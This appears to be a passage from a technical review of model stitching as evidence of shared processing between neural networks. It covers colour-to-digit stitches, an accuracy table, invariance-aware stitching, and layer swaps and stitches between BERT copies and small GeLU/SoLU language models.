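Researchers trained one network to recognise the background colour of an image and another to recognise a handwritten digit. They then trained a map to connect the early layers of the colour network to the later layers of the digit network, using images in which each digit always had its own colour. The combined network was more accurate than the digit network alone, wherever the two were joined. The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, so the researchers repeated the test with plain coloured patches and a digit network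 trained on grey digits. The map turned each colour into activations that the digit network classified as a particular digit. Accuracy was 100 per cent at every joining point, compared with 99 per cent for the digit network on its own task.

Smith and colleagues also tried harder tasks. One receiver recognised birdsong from pictures of the sound. Another was trained on Stylized ImageNet, in which altered textures force networks to rely on shape. For the last row below, the researchers used random points clustered around one random centre per category instead of a sender.

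| Sender and receiver | Cut before block 1 | Block 3 | Block 5 | Final classifier | Receiver's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58% | 62% | 70% | 74% | 60% |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 11% | 18% | 45% | 49% | 76% |
| ImageNet (ten categories) into birdsong | 15% | 25% | 76% | 88% | 78% |
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 5% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 76% |

Smith and colleagues think these stitches work because the sender's activations form a tight cluster for each category. A linear map can send each cluster's centre to a point that the receiver classifies as some other category, as long as the centres are linearly independent. Accuracy fell when they spread the noise more widely around its centres. They also stitched a digit network to itself with every label shifted by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. This worked especially well in later layers, where the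 clusters should be tightest.

Clustering may also explain why accuracy rises with depth in this table, while Lenc and Vedaldi's Places sender did worse with depth. Smith and colleagues tested most combinations on categories the sender had learned to separate. The Places network had learned to separate scenes, so its deep layers probably grouped ImageNet's objects less well. A stitching penalty at late layers may therefore mostly reflect how well the sender separates the categories, which its accuracy already indicates.

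If so, a successful stitch between two classifiers is weak evidence of shared processing near the output. It is also weak evidence near the input, where untrained senders do well. The middle layers are probably more informative on harder tasks, since the ImageNet sender reached only 25 per cent with the birdsong receiver at block 3. But the colour experiments succeeded at every depth, so on simple tasks a successful stitch is unreliable evidence even in the middle layers.

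Stitching may not identify corresponding layers either. *Model Stitching* (2022), which inspired the work of Smith and colleagues, found that a stitched network could be accurate even when a late layer of the sender fed a much earlier layer of the receiver. A failed stitch is also ambiguous, because training may not have found a good map. Csiszárik and colleagues found that training from random values usually reached about the same accuracy as training from the map that best predicted the receiver's activations, but sometimes got stuck at a poor solution.

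*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the problem to the standard version of the test, which doesn't account for the input changes each network ignores, such as changes in colour for the digit network and in shape for the colour network. The paper argues that training the map only on the final output is too lenient, and that training it to copy the receiver's activations at the cut is too strict, because later layers may not use all of them. It proposes training the map to reproduce the receiver's activations in the layers after the cut, up to the last one before the output.

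This should make the colour network a poorer match, because it can't reproduce the receiver's different responses to two handwritten 7s. The improvement may be smaller near the output, where a well-trained classifier represents all 7s nearly the same way.

### Swapping layers between language models

In language models, Brown and colleagues found a case where a late drop in similarity does correspond to a difference in function. They used the copies of BERT that had learned to judge sentence pairs either by grammar or by word overlap. All the copies came from one pretrained model, so their neurons still corresponded and layers from different copies could be joined without a map. Replacing one copy's early layers with another's barely reduced accuracy. When more than three quarters of the layers were replaced, accuracy fell a lot if the two copies came from different groups, but still barely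 fell if they came from the same group. CKA also separated the groups at these depths.

This is stronger evidence than an ordinary stitch provides, because there was no trained map that could relabel the clusters. Both groups also did about equally well on the test sentences, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. However, the result comes from fine-tuned copies of one model.

Brown and colleagues also stitched small language models with three or four layers, this time using a trained linear map. Some models used the common activation function GeLU, and others used SoLU, which amplifies large activations and shrinks small ones to make neurons easier to interpret. At every depth tested, GeLU layers worked better in a SoLU receiver than SoLU layers did in a GeLU receiver. The researchers suggest that SoLU reduces how much a layer can represent. A GeLU model stitched to itself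 did better than either mixed combination, so difficulty in training the map can't explain all of the performance lost in the mixed combinations.

Researchers can also transfer a probe from one language model to another. Usama and Chang's probe for correct answers did only slightly better than guessing after transfer, and removing the information it used changed few answers. They averaged the transfer results over all pairs of models without separating them by depth. They also say that stitching succeeds in early layers and fails in late ones, which would fit the late drop in their CKA scores. But *Revisiting Model Stitching*, the study they cite for this, joined image networks at every depth with little loss, even when one had learned from labels and the other had not.
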